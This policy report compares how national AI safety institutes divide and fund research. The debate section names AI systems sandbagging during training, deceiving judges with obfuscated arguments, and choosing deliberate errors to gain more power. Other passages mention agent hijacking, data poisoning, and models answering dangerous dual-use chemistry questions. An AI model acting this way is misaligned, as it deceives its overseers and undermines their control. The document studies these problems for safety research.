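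In practice, the remits of LASR and UK AISI overlap. LASR's mission covers risks "to and from AI". UK AISI studies attacks that corrupt a model's training data or hide instructions in text that an AI agent will read, and it has offered the public rewards for finding ways to hijack agents. An outsider with a new method of hijacking agents could reasonably take it to either body. LASR also helps UK AISI identify cyber scenarios.

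Two older bodies have clearer roles. The National Cyber Security Centre is the government's technical authority on cyber security, including the security of AI. The Ministry of Defence's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) works with UK AISI to assess what advanced models can do in dual-use science. Both bodies bring knowledge of particular threats, and UK AISI brings knowledge of AI models and relationships with the companies that make them. This is a sensible way to divide the work, provided that somebody leads each project.

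It isn't always clear which body leads. In October 2026, AI minister Kanishka Narayan said that UK AISI, the National Cyber Security Centre and the culture department would jointly develop ways to respond to incidents involving AI agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. The culture department is involved because it took over cyber security policy in the July reorganisation, as SC Magazine UK explained. Eastern Eye reported that the government is also spending £60 million on a new National Cyber Shield, which will use AI agents to strengthen defences, and £70 million on a new centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure. UK AISI's agenda already included research on protecting systems against AI-driven attacks, so it and the two new bodies will need to agree on who studies which defences.

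### The AI Biosecurity Lab

The newest organisation working in a related area is the AI Biosecurity Lab. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*, it will be an independent non-profit and will initially work to detect new biological threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. Its partners include Dstl, the public-health and animal-health agencies, and the medicines regulator.

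The lab will therefore mostly use AI models as tools, while UK AISI tests the same models for possible dangers. If the lab keeps to its initial tasks, there should be little duplication. But the government also wants it to strengthen resilience to biological risks "enabled by advances in AI", and studying those risks will require finding out what the models can do. The Cabinet Office compares the two bodies only on recruitment and autonomy, and does not divide biological research between them.

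The lab's funding is one reason to keep the testing at UK AISI. On top of the government's money, OpenAI has promised £100 million in computing and model credits, and access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic has promised up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support, and Google DeepMind will collaborate on research. An organisation that relies on these companies for its daily work would find it awkward to report that their models are dangerous. UK AISI also depends on companies for access, but they supply a smaller share of its resources.

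None of these British documents names anyone to decide who researches a question when two bodies want to, or when neither does. The agencies may have private agreements, and Dstl is well placed to notice duplicated biological work because it partners with both UK AISI and the lab. The July reorganisation also created an AI Taskforce in the prime minister's office to drive overall AI strategy. The Taskforce could settle such disputes, but the fact sheet does not give it that job.

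### American boundaries

CAISI has had less freedom to choose its work. According to NIST, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave it seventeen tasks, including national-security tests, voluntary standards and analysis of global competition. Some would rank low under the British rule. For example, the plan calls for research on whether leading Chinese models follow Communist Party talking points. That matters to an administration concerned with competition from China, but the harm is less severe than that of a biological attack and doesn't depend on a model being especially capable.

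CAISI also has to split AI research with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. In a March update, NIST (2026) gave CAISI the work on national-security risks, Chinese models and attacks on AI agents. The laboratory tests AI-generated text, images and video, and helps organisations assess the effects of the systems they use. Both work on general methods for evaluating AI systems reliably.

CAISI leads the cross-government taskforce for national-security tests, called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). Its founding members came from the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies, according to NIST.

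TRAINS lets these agencies share CAISI's access to models. Companies often give CAISI versions with weakened safeguards or none, so that testers can see what the model can do. In May, NIST (2026) said that evaluators from across government may take part in the tests, which can happen in classified settings. Each agency can then contribute its expertise without negotiating separately with every company. CAISI also passes the findings to national-security agencies. The arrangement is better defined than the British one, because CAISI chairs it and NIST calls it the "central hub". But in its March update NIST did not say which agency leads on which danger.

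CAISI can also choose a subject and have a company do much of the work. Scale AI, which builds tests for governments and businesses, asked which area of national security it should start with, and the government chose chemistry. The government contributed its knowledge of the risks, and Scale had the capacity to build the test. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the result, DualChem, a set of 600 questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 leading models, which were generally about 50% accurate, with the best at about 67%. The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous.

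CAISI's central role became less secure in June 2026, when an executive order directed national-security agencies to build classified tests of models' cyber abilities. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. A White House security memo from the same period left CAISI out of its section on AI threats. But CAISI kept testing models and working with other agencies.

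At the end of September, NIST still described CAISI's cyber team as testing models' ability to find and exploit software flaws. At least two parts of the federal government therefore work on the same subject. CAISI's tests could be a useful check on the classified tests if CAISI worked separately and each side saw the other's results.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA's director sets the standard for the classified tests and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert checks for errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, do the checking. These centres have secure buildings and do not depend on money from AI developers. But they already work for the agencies whose judgements they would check, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the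 government.

### When research plans are secret

Boundaries between a public institute's research and other organisations' work are harder to respect when outsiders can't see them. The UK AI Security Institute published its agenda partly to encourage other organisations to work on the same problems, but it also says that, because its work is sensitive, "we cannot publish the full scope of our methods and research objectives". It names dual-use science as a priority but gives no details of that work. Dual-use science is the area with the strongest case for government research, and also where a boundary with the AI Biosecurity Lab is most needed.

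The institute's only explanation is sensitivity, but there are plausible reasons for secrecy. A list of the laboratory skills it tests could show an attacker which steps experts consider hardest. Some of its questions may come from intelligence it has no right to reveal. Published tests also lose value if developers train their models on them. FedScoop reported that Max Fenkell of Scale AI gave this reason for keeping DualChem's questions private.

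These are good reasons to hide test questions, detailed methods and some specific aims, but much weaker reasons to hide every broad topic. NIST says publicly that CAISI's chemical and biological team evaluates models that predict and design biological molecules, and that it creates tests to track their progress. A university can learn something about what CAISI covers from that description, which gives an attacker no instructions for making anything. UK AISI could probably publish a similar description.

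Suppose a university team could study whether untrained people can follow a model's laboratory instructions. The study is worth 10 units if UK AISI is not already doing it and 2 if it is. The team's other option is worth 7 in either case. If the team thinks there is a 50% chance that the institute is already doing the study, the laboratory study is worth 6 on average, so the team chooses the other option. In the half of cases where the institute is not doing the study, nobody does it, even though it is the more valuable option. If the team knew what the institute was doing, it would do the laboratory study when the institute was not and choose the other option when it was, which would produce 8.5 units on average instead of 7.

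Secrecy can create gaps as well as duplication, because a funder that sees "dual-use science" on the institute's list could assume that the government is covering the whole field.

The figure of 2 may be too low, however. If UK AISI keeps its results private, a university that repeats the study and publishes it gives other researchers and the public results they would not otherwise have. The university would still have to consider whether its results were safe to publish.

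In the United States, secrecy also covers results, since CAISI has stopped publishing its assessments of models. Analysts told the Hindustan Times that sharing findings with outsiders was unlikely to continue if security agencies gained more control. Outsiders would then be unable to plan their research around CAISI's or build on its findings.

UK AISI invites potential collaborators to get in touch, so a researcher can ask whether it is already working on a question. Asking works better for researchers who already know someone at the institute, and answering takes up staff time. The institute may also be unable to answer openly, because if it says no whenever it is not working on something, people will take a refusal to answer as a yes. It would be safer to list the questions it wants others to take on and say nothing about the rest.

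## Institutes built from existing universities and laboratories

UK AISI does much of its work in-house with its own researchers. Several other governments have given the national role to existing universities and laboratories. In Singapore and South Korea, one existing organisation hosts the institute. France, India and China have federations of organisations that work under a shared name but keep their own staff. Canada has split its programme between one organisation that funds researchers' own ideas and another that does work the government requests.

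These designs often split the research agenda, the researchers' contracts, the money and any confidential information between different bodies, whereas UK AISI mostly holds all four itself. This separation can make duplicated research harder to prevent, because a body that notices a repeated project may not control the money needed to stop it, and the body that does may never hear about the project.

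### A single host in Singapore and South Korea

Singapore chose the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, which is older than the AI safety institutes, as its own institute. *NTU to set up $50m centre to advance digital trust technologies*, from Singapore's Economic Development Board, covers the centre's announcement in 2022, when its planned subjects included privacy protection, data sharing and digital identity. According to the Digital Trust Centre's *About Us*, a S$50 million grant began that October. The National Research Foundation and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency for the digital and media industries, provide the money. IMDA made the centre Singapore's AI safety institute on 22 May 2024.

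The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us* describes the Digital Trust Centre and IMDA as partners in this work. The centre lists the institute's first four subjects as testing, safer model design, content assurance and governance. IMDA is also one of the funders, so it can probably get the agenda it wants. Much of this work doesn't need weapons-related secrets, which would be hard to keep on a university campus. For example, Singapore and UK AISI have led joint tests of how models behave in different languages.

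South Korea's science ministry opened the country's AI safety institute in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a large government-funded research organisation. Companies, universities and other laboratories joined a consortium around it. The institute therefore has a core staff with one employer and can find outside specialists through the consortium. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also gives the institute a legal basis. American lawmakers were still trying to give CAISI one in July 2026.

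### Federations in France, India and China

The French government announced its National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of AI (INESIA) in January 2025 without creating a new legal body. INESIA brings together the national cybersecurity agency (ANSSI), the computing research institute Inria, the national measurement and testing laboratory (LNE), and PEReN, a government team that helps regulators examine digital platforms. The prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security steers it together with the economy ministry's directorate for business. Each member still employs its own researchers.

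In the same month, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced a hub-and-spoke institute. The hub is the government's IndiaAI Mission, and the spokes are universities and other partners that take on projects. The hub pays for the projects, so it has more control over the agenda than the two French offices, whose members have their own budgets.

China's AI Safety and Development Association is the loosest of the three. It appeared in February 2025 at an event alongside the Paris AI summit, as a Chinese counterpart to other countries' institutes. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of AI and a research academy under the industry ministry. The association serves as a point of contact for foreign institutes, while its members do the testing and research under their own names.

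The table simplifies these arrangements. Its last column is partly inference, based on which bodies have government authority or already handle secrets.

| Country | Who sets the agenda | Who employs the researchers | Who holds the money | Who would receive confidential information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | The centre and IMDA | The host university | IMDA and the National Research Foundation | The centre or IMDA |
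| South Korea | The institute and the science ministry | ETRI | The science ministry, through ETRI | The institute |
| France | Two government offices, with the members | Each member | Each member | The defence secretariat and ANSSI |
| India | The IndiaAI Mission | Partner universities and others | The IndiaAI Mission | The ministry behind the mission |
| China | Each member | Each member | Each member | Each member separately |
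| Canada | Researchers and CIFAR for one stream, government for the other | Universities, and the National Research Council | The innovation department, then CIFAR and the National Research Council | The department and the National Research Council |

### Canada's two streams

Canada launched its institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. According to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the minister, an office in the department coordinates policy and deals with foreign institutes. Most of the research happens outside that office, in two streams.

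The first stream is for questions that researchers propose. The department funds it through a contribution agreement with CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation that also runs the national programme of AI research posts. The second stream is for questions the government wants answered. The National Research Council, the government's largest research organisation, carries it out under a memorandum of understanding with the department.

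According to *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026), CIFAR received C$27 million. If all of that came from the original C$50 million, C$23 million was left for everything else, or C$4.6 million a year, a small fraction of UK AISI's budget.

By the end of 2025, the NRC had started 13 projects, on subjects such as deepfake detection, safe robots and the risks of autonomous agents. CIFAR had funded 12, of which ten were small grants and two were larger "Solution Networks", one on AI-generated evidence in the courts and the other on AI models' bias against dialects. CIFAR's total reached 16 in February 2026, when it added projects through the Alignment Project, a joint international fund.

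CIFAR has been slow to award its C$27 million. It awarded C$2.4 million in 2025, about 9% of the total, while an even split over five years would have been C$5.4 million a year. A new programme does need time to recruit reviewers and write its rules, and in March 2026 CIFAR announced over C$1 million more for work on social questions.

### How a question gets into each stream

A question usually enters the first stream through an open call. CIFAR's *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety* (2025) describes one such call, which offered up to C$70,000 a year for up to two years. The lead applicant had to be a social scientist or humanities scholar with a post at a Canadian university. CIFAR suggested questions, such as what AI governance can learn from nuclear power and aviation, but also welcomed other topics. Applicants had to explain how their project addressed the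 Canadian institute's priorities, so the government had some influence over the subjects without choosing the projects.

Outside experts and an advisory council then scored each proposal. Social impact made up 35% of the score, originality and significance together 25%, the applicants' record 15%, the feasibility of the plan 15%, and the mix of disciplines 10%. The council advises CIFAR, which runs the programme independently of the department, so CIFAR appears to make the final decision.

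This gives researchers a lot of freedom, but the pool of people is small. Research Money's *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* reports that the council's members came from Canada's three national AI institutes, the NRC and the University of British Columbia. Researchers at the same institutes are obvious candidates for the grants. The council also took its first topics from the International AI Safety Report, whose lead author, Yoshua Bengio, then led one of the first ten projects. This isn't improper, since Bengio is one of the world's best-known AI researchers. But a question that nobody in this circle finds interesting is unlikely to be funded, and the outside reviewers only see questions that somebody has proposed.

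How projects enter the second stream is less clear. The department describes the stream as work "supporting the government's priorities on AI safety", including joint tests with foreign institutes. Its office presumably agrees on the subjects with the NRC, but neither the department's briefing nor its *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* page gives selection criteria or identifies who approves a project. When the institute opened, Ottawa was still working out which risks to test for and whether to test models before release, a senior official told The Logic.

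Ministers can also add a research subject directly. In December 2026, days after an attack on a federal export-control system, AI minister Evan Solomon announced C$2 million for the Canadian institute to study cyber defence (Global News, *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board*, 2026). This approach can fund a neglected subject quickly, but it can also fund one that other agencies already cover, since nobody has to compare the proposal with existing work first.

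### What stops both streams from funding the same project

The main safeguard against duplicate research is the NRC's seat on CIFAR's advisory council, which meets monthly. If a university proposes a deepfake detector that the NRC is already building, the NRC's representative can tell the other members. This works only if the representative knows about all the NRC's projects and is allowed to discuss them. The published arrangements give CIFAR no equivalent say over the NRC's projects.

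The scoring rules are a weaker safeguard. Suppose a proposal would score 80 out of 100 on every criterion, but reviewers learn that the NRC has a similar project and cut its score for originality and significance to 40. Its total falls to 70, which may still be enough to win a grant. CIFAR also did not ask applicants whether the NRC or anyone else was doing similar work.

The department funds both streams, so it could catch repeated projects that the council misses, but how much it can do about them is less clear. CIFAR's independence protects researchers from ministers who dislike their questions, but also makes it awkward for the department to overrule a grant.

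The two streams cover some of the same subjects, including AI-generated content. The NRC is studying how to detect deepfakes, one of CIFAR's networks is studying fake evidence in court, and another CIFAR project is building a system to help civil society groups spot disinformation campaigns. These projects have different users and probably complement each other. The greater risk is not duplication but a failure to share results, since a court needs to know how often a detector is wrong.

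Duplication is more likely in model testing. The Vector Institute in Toronto, one of the three national AI institutes, assessed the reliability and accuracy of 11 leading models as part of CIFAR's programme, while the NRC was developing its own benchmarks and evaluations. If both ran the same public tests on the same models, the second set of results would add little.

One person could check for this in a day. At the end of 2025, one stream had 12 projects and the other had 13, which makes 156 possible pairs, but that person would only need to read 25 one-page summaries to pick out the few pairs worth discussing. The department could ask for the summaries before either stream approved a project, and publish most of them.

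Even that would miss work outside both streams. Gowling WLG's *Investing In Intelligence* (2026) notes that Canada is investing C$150 million in LawZero, a Montréal non-profit that Bengio founded to develop safe AI, alongside €100 million from Germany. Canada's share alone is three times the safety institute's original budget. Bengio also leads a C$100,000 project in the CIFAR stream on the hidden reasons behind language models' decisions, a subject close to LawZero's work, according to CKPG Today's *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption* (2025). Accidental duplication is unlikely because Bengio leads both, but future projects that overlap in this way may have different leaders.

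### Whether a federation avoids duplication

The argument for federation is that each member already has a speciality, so it should be obvious where most questions belong. In France's INESIA, for example, ANSSI knows about cyberattacks and LNE knows how to test products. The argument is plausible, but both had these specialities before INESIA existed, so INESIA reduces duplication only if its members now tell each other about projects before starting them, or give up work that another member can do better.

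Some questions also fall within more than one member's field. Testing whether an AI agent can break into a computer network involves cybersecurity, measurement and computer science, so ANSSI, LNE and Inria could each reasonably start on it. The two offices that steer INESIA can ask one of them to lead, but each member has its own budget and can continue its own work anyway. The offices may disagree, since one is responsible for security and the other for French business.

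India's hub can prevent duplicate work more easily than China's association because it can refuse to pay for the same project twice. The association's members include organisations that compete for staff and prestige, and it has little to offer a member in return for dropping a project. A centre that sees proposals early and funds them therefore helps most, but a federation may lack one.

If a hub with strong central control removes every project that appears to duplicate another, everyone could end up using the approach its own experts prefer, like Kitcher's chemists. Canada's open calls offer some protection, because a researcher whose idea does not appeal to the government can take it to CIFAR.

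This reasoning is much weaker evidence than a record of proposals that a federation dropped or changed because another member was already doing the work. Canada's public lists contain only projects that went ahead, so readers can't tell from them how many duplicate projects the advisory council prevented.

### What governments gain and give up

A country that uses existing institutions doesn't have to build a laboratory or persuade a hundred specialists to change jobs. Singapore could name an institute in a day because the centre already had staff and a grant. Canada could fund lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists at several universities for C$100,000 a project. The approach is especially valuable for subjects such as persuasion and bias, where government has little advantage over academics.

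Building an institute from existing universities and laboratories suits urgent testing less well. CIFAR's call for social science projects opened on 3 October 2025, with decisions due in January and work due to start by the end of March. A six-month wait is reasonable for a study of public attitudes to AI, but far too long for testing a model just before its release. That testing needs staff already in post, with software and computing power ready to use.

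Canada was slow to recruit a head for its testing laboratory. The National Research Council of Canada's *AI Safety Lab Lead (RCO)* was a job advertisement for someone to set up a new laboratory to test advanced models. Applications closed in June 2026, 19 months after the Canadian institute's launch. The top salary for the grade was about C$168,000, well below what UK AISI can pay. The laboratory's head reports to managers at the council, but the institute provides the money and the department may make requests. If two requests clash, at least two organisations will have to agree on which goes first.

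The small budget may explain much of this delay, since an in-house institute with C$50 million over five years would also have struggled. McLauchlan's (2026) *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* reports that the government promised the Canadian institute another C$50 million in June 2026. Digital Watch's *Canada expands AI strategy with safety measures* lists model evaluations among the purposes of the new funding. If the laboratory is still short of staff after this funding, the divided design will be a likelier cause.

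Security clearance is harder to fix with money. The laboratory's head needs only Reliability Status, which requires a background check covering the past five years and does not give access to classified information. Yet Canada and Britain agreed in October 2026 to share sensitive reports on AI through the Five Eyes, their intelligence partnership with the United States, Australia and New Zealand, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026). Someone with only Reliability Status could not read a classified report, even if it described a danger that the laboratory should test for. The NRC can seek higher clearance for a few staff. Universities would find that much harder, because many of their researchers come from abroad and expect to publish. France has less of a problem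 because the defence secretariat and ANSSI already handle secrets.

Finally, a government may put a new label on work that would have happened anyway. Singapore's host centre and its grant both date from 2022, so naming the centre an institute added neither, though its research shifted from privacy and digital identity towards testing AI models. IndiaAI chose eight projects on responsible AI in October 2024, three months before Vaishnaw announced the institute, so counting them as the institute's output would overstate what it added.

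There is better evidence of new work in Canada. The NRC's laboratory is new, and Amii, the national AI institute in Edmonton, set up a five-person safety team after the Canadian AI Safety Institute launched (Amii, 2026). The small grants are harder to judge, because a professor can describe an existing project as safety research, and a one-year grant may pay for a postdoctoral researcher whom the professor would have hired anyway. CIFAR could ask applicants what they would do without the money, and later check what the unsuccessful ones did. If most went ahead with their projects anyway, the grants mainly change how researchers describe their work.

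## Published research problems and joint grant funds

CIFAR mostly lets Canadian researchers propose their own questions. UK AISI's alignment team instead starts with an argument that an AI system is safe, identifies the steps that nobody can yet support, and publishes them as research problems. The institute pays outside teams to work on them. Its *Grants* page directs applicants to lists of such problems, which the institute calls problem books.

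*UK AISI's Alignment Team* (2025) argues that the most useful research depends on what everyone else is doing, but researchers often can't see how their work connects with other people's. They tend to choose problems that are theoretically attractive or easy to test, and neglect others even when a whole safety method depends on them. A public list of the steps missing from a safety argument makes the neglected problems easier to see. It can also attract people who have never worked on AI safety, since a mathematician can often work on one step without studying the whole argument.

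### From a safety argument to a list of problems

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The alignment team says it is still far from being able to write one based on mathematical guarantees, so it writes sketches, which are outlines with some steps missing.

Its main example is debate, a proposed way to train AI systems to be honest. Two systems argue about the answer to a question, a human judges the debate, and training rewards each system according to the result. If telling the truth is the best way to win, as researchers hope, people could supervise systems that know much more than they do. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines the argument a developer would have to make. The argument has four main claims, and the table gives a problem from the team's list for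 each. The match between claims, problems and researchers is approximate.

| What the developer must show | A missing step | Who might work on it |
|---|---|---|
| Training taught the systems to debate well | Stopping a system from deliberately avoiding good strategies during training | Machine-learning researchers and learning theorists |
| The debate rewards correct answers | Stopping a liar from winning with an argument too complicated to refute | Complexity theorists |
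| The systems behave the same way once people use them | Continuing to train them on the new questions they meet | Machine-learning researchers |
| Being right most of the time is safe enough | Stopping a system from choosing when to be wrong | Learning theorists |

The last problem shows why a mathematical guarantee may not be enough. Learning theory can usually guarantee a success rate of 1 − ε, where ε is a small error rate. If ε is 0.0001, a system that answers a million questions will get about 100 wrong. If those errors are random, most may do little harm. But an advanced system might be able to choose its errors, and it could make all 100 on questions about whether to trust it with more power while keeping the same success rate. Researchers therefore need to find a stronger guarantee, or a way of using the system in which no single answer can do much damage.

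The team thinks ten times as many theorists could work on alignment using only the problems already written down, because most can be solved separately. This may be optimistic, since the team also says the links between problems are hard to spot. For example, a debate method that assumes human judges make only random mistakes will be little use if judges are consistently wrong about certain topics.

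### One problem from start to finish

Outsiders can follow the history of one research problem, that of arguments too complicated to refute. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed a form of debate for systems with unlimited computing power, according to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026). In 2020, Barnes pointed out that this form of debate would fail for real systems, and called the difficulty the obfuscated arguments problem.

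Suppose a dishonest system gives an argument with 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong. The human judge has time to check only one step, so the honest system has to choose which one. The judge will see the mistake if the honest system can find the wrong step. Otherwise the honest system has to guess, and it will guess correctly an average of only once in 1,000 debates.

The problem is worse in the formal version, where the liar can produce such an argument in polynomial time but the honest system may need exponential time to refute it. For a problem of size 50, a method that takes *n*² steps needs 2,500, while one that takes 2ⁿ needs more than a quadrillion.

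A 2024 method called doubly-efficient debate works for systems with limited computing power, but it solves a narrower class of problems. In 2025, a team that included UK AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, published another method, prover-estimator debate. One system, the prover, breaks its answer into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, assigns each one a probability of being true. The estimator therefore no longer has to find the one wrong step.

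But this method works only if the reasoning is stable, meaning that small errors in the steps do not change the answer. A count of 1,000 ballots that one candidate wins by 400 is stable, because a few misread ballots will not change the winner. In a proof where every step depends on the one before, a single error can invalidate the conclusion. The alignment team expected most real reasoning to have at least one unstable point, so it asked outside researchers for methods that need less stability.

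Research published since then has narrowed the problem but not solved it. *How to Avoid Debate*, published in July 2026, acknowledges support from the Alignment Project, UK AISI's fund for this research. It uses interactive proofs, in which a single system, the prover, has to convince a checker without an opponent. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* followed in October and studies stability directly. It also describes a 2026 construction that uses a single prover and works under either of two conditions. Either the answer must survive errors in a small fraction of the replies from an oracle, which stands in for human judgement in this kind of theory, or the oracle must have a simple algebraic structure. Human judgement probably doesn't have such a structure, so some form of stability still seems necessary.

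It is also unclear how much of this work the grant caused. *How to Avoid Debate* cites two forum posts on debate with an access date of 26 June 2025, a month before the Alignment Project opened. Unless the authors copied those references from elsewhere, they were already interested in the problem. The grant may still have let them finish sooner or do more.

UK AISI gets results through regular meetings, usually monthly calls, and a final report. Staff check these to see whether the team delivered the agreed outcomes. To find out whether the safety argument is now stronger, someone at the institute also has to add the new result to the sketch and see which steps are still missing.

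### The Alignment Project

In July 2025, Britain launched the Alignment Project with over £15 million, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. By February 2026 the total was £27 million. Its funders fall into three groups:

- Public bodies: UK AISI, the Canadian and Australian institutes, CIFAR, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI, which funds most British public research), and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British agency for high-risk research.
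- Companies: Anthropic and Amazon Web Services from the start, and OpenAI and Microsoft from February 2026.
- Philanthropic and private funders: Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, the Safe AI Fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures and Renaissance Philanthropy.

OpenAI's £5.6 million was about a fifth of the total and almost half of the new money.

UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first round attracted more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, so at most 7.5% of applications succeeded. The winners came from eight countries, according to DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, with an average of £450,000 (£27 million across 60 projects).

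Selection had two stages. Applicants first sent a short proposal and had to convince UK AISI that it was relevant, feasible, innovative and useful in practice, and that they could deliver it. Each shortlisted team then spent a few weeks improving its plan with a research sponsor from UK AISI. A separate panel then assessed the full application, and a selection board made the decision.

UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* set a tight schedule. Proposals were due by 10 September 2025, and the first results were due a week later. The three main sections of a proposal could total 1,200 words, so 800 proposals could contain almost a million. Staff could start reading before the deadline, but they can't have had long to read proposals that arrived on the last day.

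The short projects were also awkward for universities. UK AISI recommended four to six months for projects it funded directly and six to 24 months for the rest. A professor who has to advertise a post and wait for someone to move could use up most of six months before starting. When applicants raised this, the institute said they could include recruitment time in their plans. Even so, a short grant is easiest for teams that already have staff, while the fund's stated aim was to bring in new people. Before the first deadline, *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference* (Irving, 2025) listed experts in complexity theory, learning dynamics and software verification, including people who had never worked on safety.

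The first 60 projects cover a wide range of subjects. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying which rules and incentives would keep AI systems under control. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict. Other researchers are already using some of this work. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), a September paper produced with the Australian institute, cites a paper by Bergemann, Morris and a colleague on incentives for alignment and control.

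In February 2026, UK AISI said that a second funding round would open that summer. It later wrote on the fund's website, *The Alignment Project*, that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026 but expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason there. The 700 or more unsuccessful applicants may have planned around a second round, and new teams are less likely to take up a published problem if they don't know when money will be available.

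### UK AISI's other grants

The Systemic AI Safety Grants were the institute's first programme. The government announced them at the Seoul AI summit in 2024, and UK AISI runs them with the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), part of UKRI. They fund research on what could go wrong when hospitals, banks and power companies depend on AI. UK AISI selected 20 projects. UK AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants FAQ* (2024) covers a second phase of funding, which lets a funder start with small projects and give more money to the ones that work.

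In March 2025 the institute opened the Challenge Fund, which offers universities and non-profits between £50,000 and £200,000 for work on problems such as cyberattacks and the misuse of AI. The institute promised to shortlist proposals within two to four weeks and to decide within four weeks of a full application. This schedule suits urgent questions better than a single annual deadline. The fund also asks for research that would not happen without the grant, which addresses the doubt about Canada's small grants, although applicants have a reason to claim this even when it isn't true.

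The Systemic AI Safety Grants and the Alignment Project pay outsiders for research in which government has little advantage. The Challenge Fund is closer to the institute's in-house research on cyberattacks and safeguards, so its staff need to check proposals against unpublished work as well as other grants.

UK AISI encouraged unsuccessful applicants to the two earlier programmes to try the Alignment Project. This saves good proposals that reached the wrong fund.

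### How a joint fund can prevent double funding

Suppose two funders have £1 million each and receive the same four proposals, A, B, C and D, each costing £500,000. Both rank the proposals in that order and think all four are worth funding. If they decide separately, both choose A and B, and they either pay twice for the same work or discover the overlap after turning away C and D. If they decide together, they can fund all four.

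The Alignment Project works like the joint decision, because an applicant applies once to the whole group of funders. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), applicants must declare other funding, and the institute rejects exact copies of earlier proposals. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* also excludes the cost of activities that someone else already pays for in full.

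These rules prevent two funders from covering the same costs. They do much less to stop two teams from doing the same research, since each team can truthfully say that nobody else is funding its work. The selection panel could notice the overlap, but only if it receives both proposals.

The Alignment Project is funding work by LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's non-profit, on Scientist AI, a system designed to be safe because one part suggests explanations and another checks them. Canada and Germany also fund LawZero directly. The Alignment Project's grant may pay for something that the other money does not cover. But a declaration that an activity has no other funding means less when an organisation has several large public funders, because the organisation can use its general funds for whatever the grants leave out.

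Members of the fund also support similar research outside it. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* received money from the Australian institute's parent department. ARIA and Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, supported one author of *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (November 2026). With the two papers on stability and interactive proofs, that makes four theoretical papers on debate or alternatives to it in five months. They ask different questions, so this looks more like useful overlap than duplication. But the joint fund's panel would not automatically see a proposal sent only to ARIA or the Australian department.

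The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, also gave 11 organisations more than $5 million through its AI Safety Fund, according to its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The grants covered subjects close to the Challenge Fund's, such as biosecurity, cybersecurity and tests of AI agents. The two funds could catch most duplicate applications by sharing a short list of the proposals they are considering. They would need the applicants' permission, because researchers don't want competitors to see their ideas.

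### One problem list and one first filter

A joint fund can also make funders' choices more alike. Suppose a good but unusual proposal has a 20% chance of being accepted by any one panel. If the researcher can apply to two independent funders, the chance that at least one accepts is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36%. If the funders merge their panels, that chance falls to 20%.

Each funder in the Alignment Project may score applications by its own criteria, which preserves some variety. But UK AISI's research sponsors reviewed the short proposals first, and at least 87% of applications did not get past that stage. Other funders probably never saw unusual ideas that did not appeal to these sponsors.

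The problem list also leans towards the institute's own interests. *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* says that many of its alignment questions are about debate and related ways of supervising AI systems because UK AISI's teams and their collaborators have worked on those subjects. Irving helped invent debate and was the institute's chief scientist when the fund opened, so the list very likely reflects his interests. To limit this effect, UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* invites ideas from outside the list and points applicants to lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research, a non-profit laboratory.

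A reader who commented on the alignment team's agenda did not expect debate to work, but thought that solving many of the smaller problems would be useful anyway. That is a good reason to break an approach into parts. A method for stopping systems from holding back during training would help with almost any kind of training, but a theorem about how much stability prover-estimator debate needs would be much less useful if nobody uses debate.

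The fund's seven expert advisers guide its direction and research focus. They include psychologists, machine-learning researchers and theoretical computer scientists. Two of the theorists, Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, have praised the fund for seeking provable guarantees. The board would also benefit from researchers who think such guarantees will never cover real AI systems.

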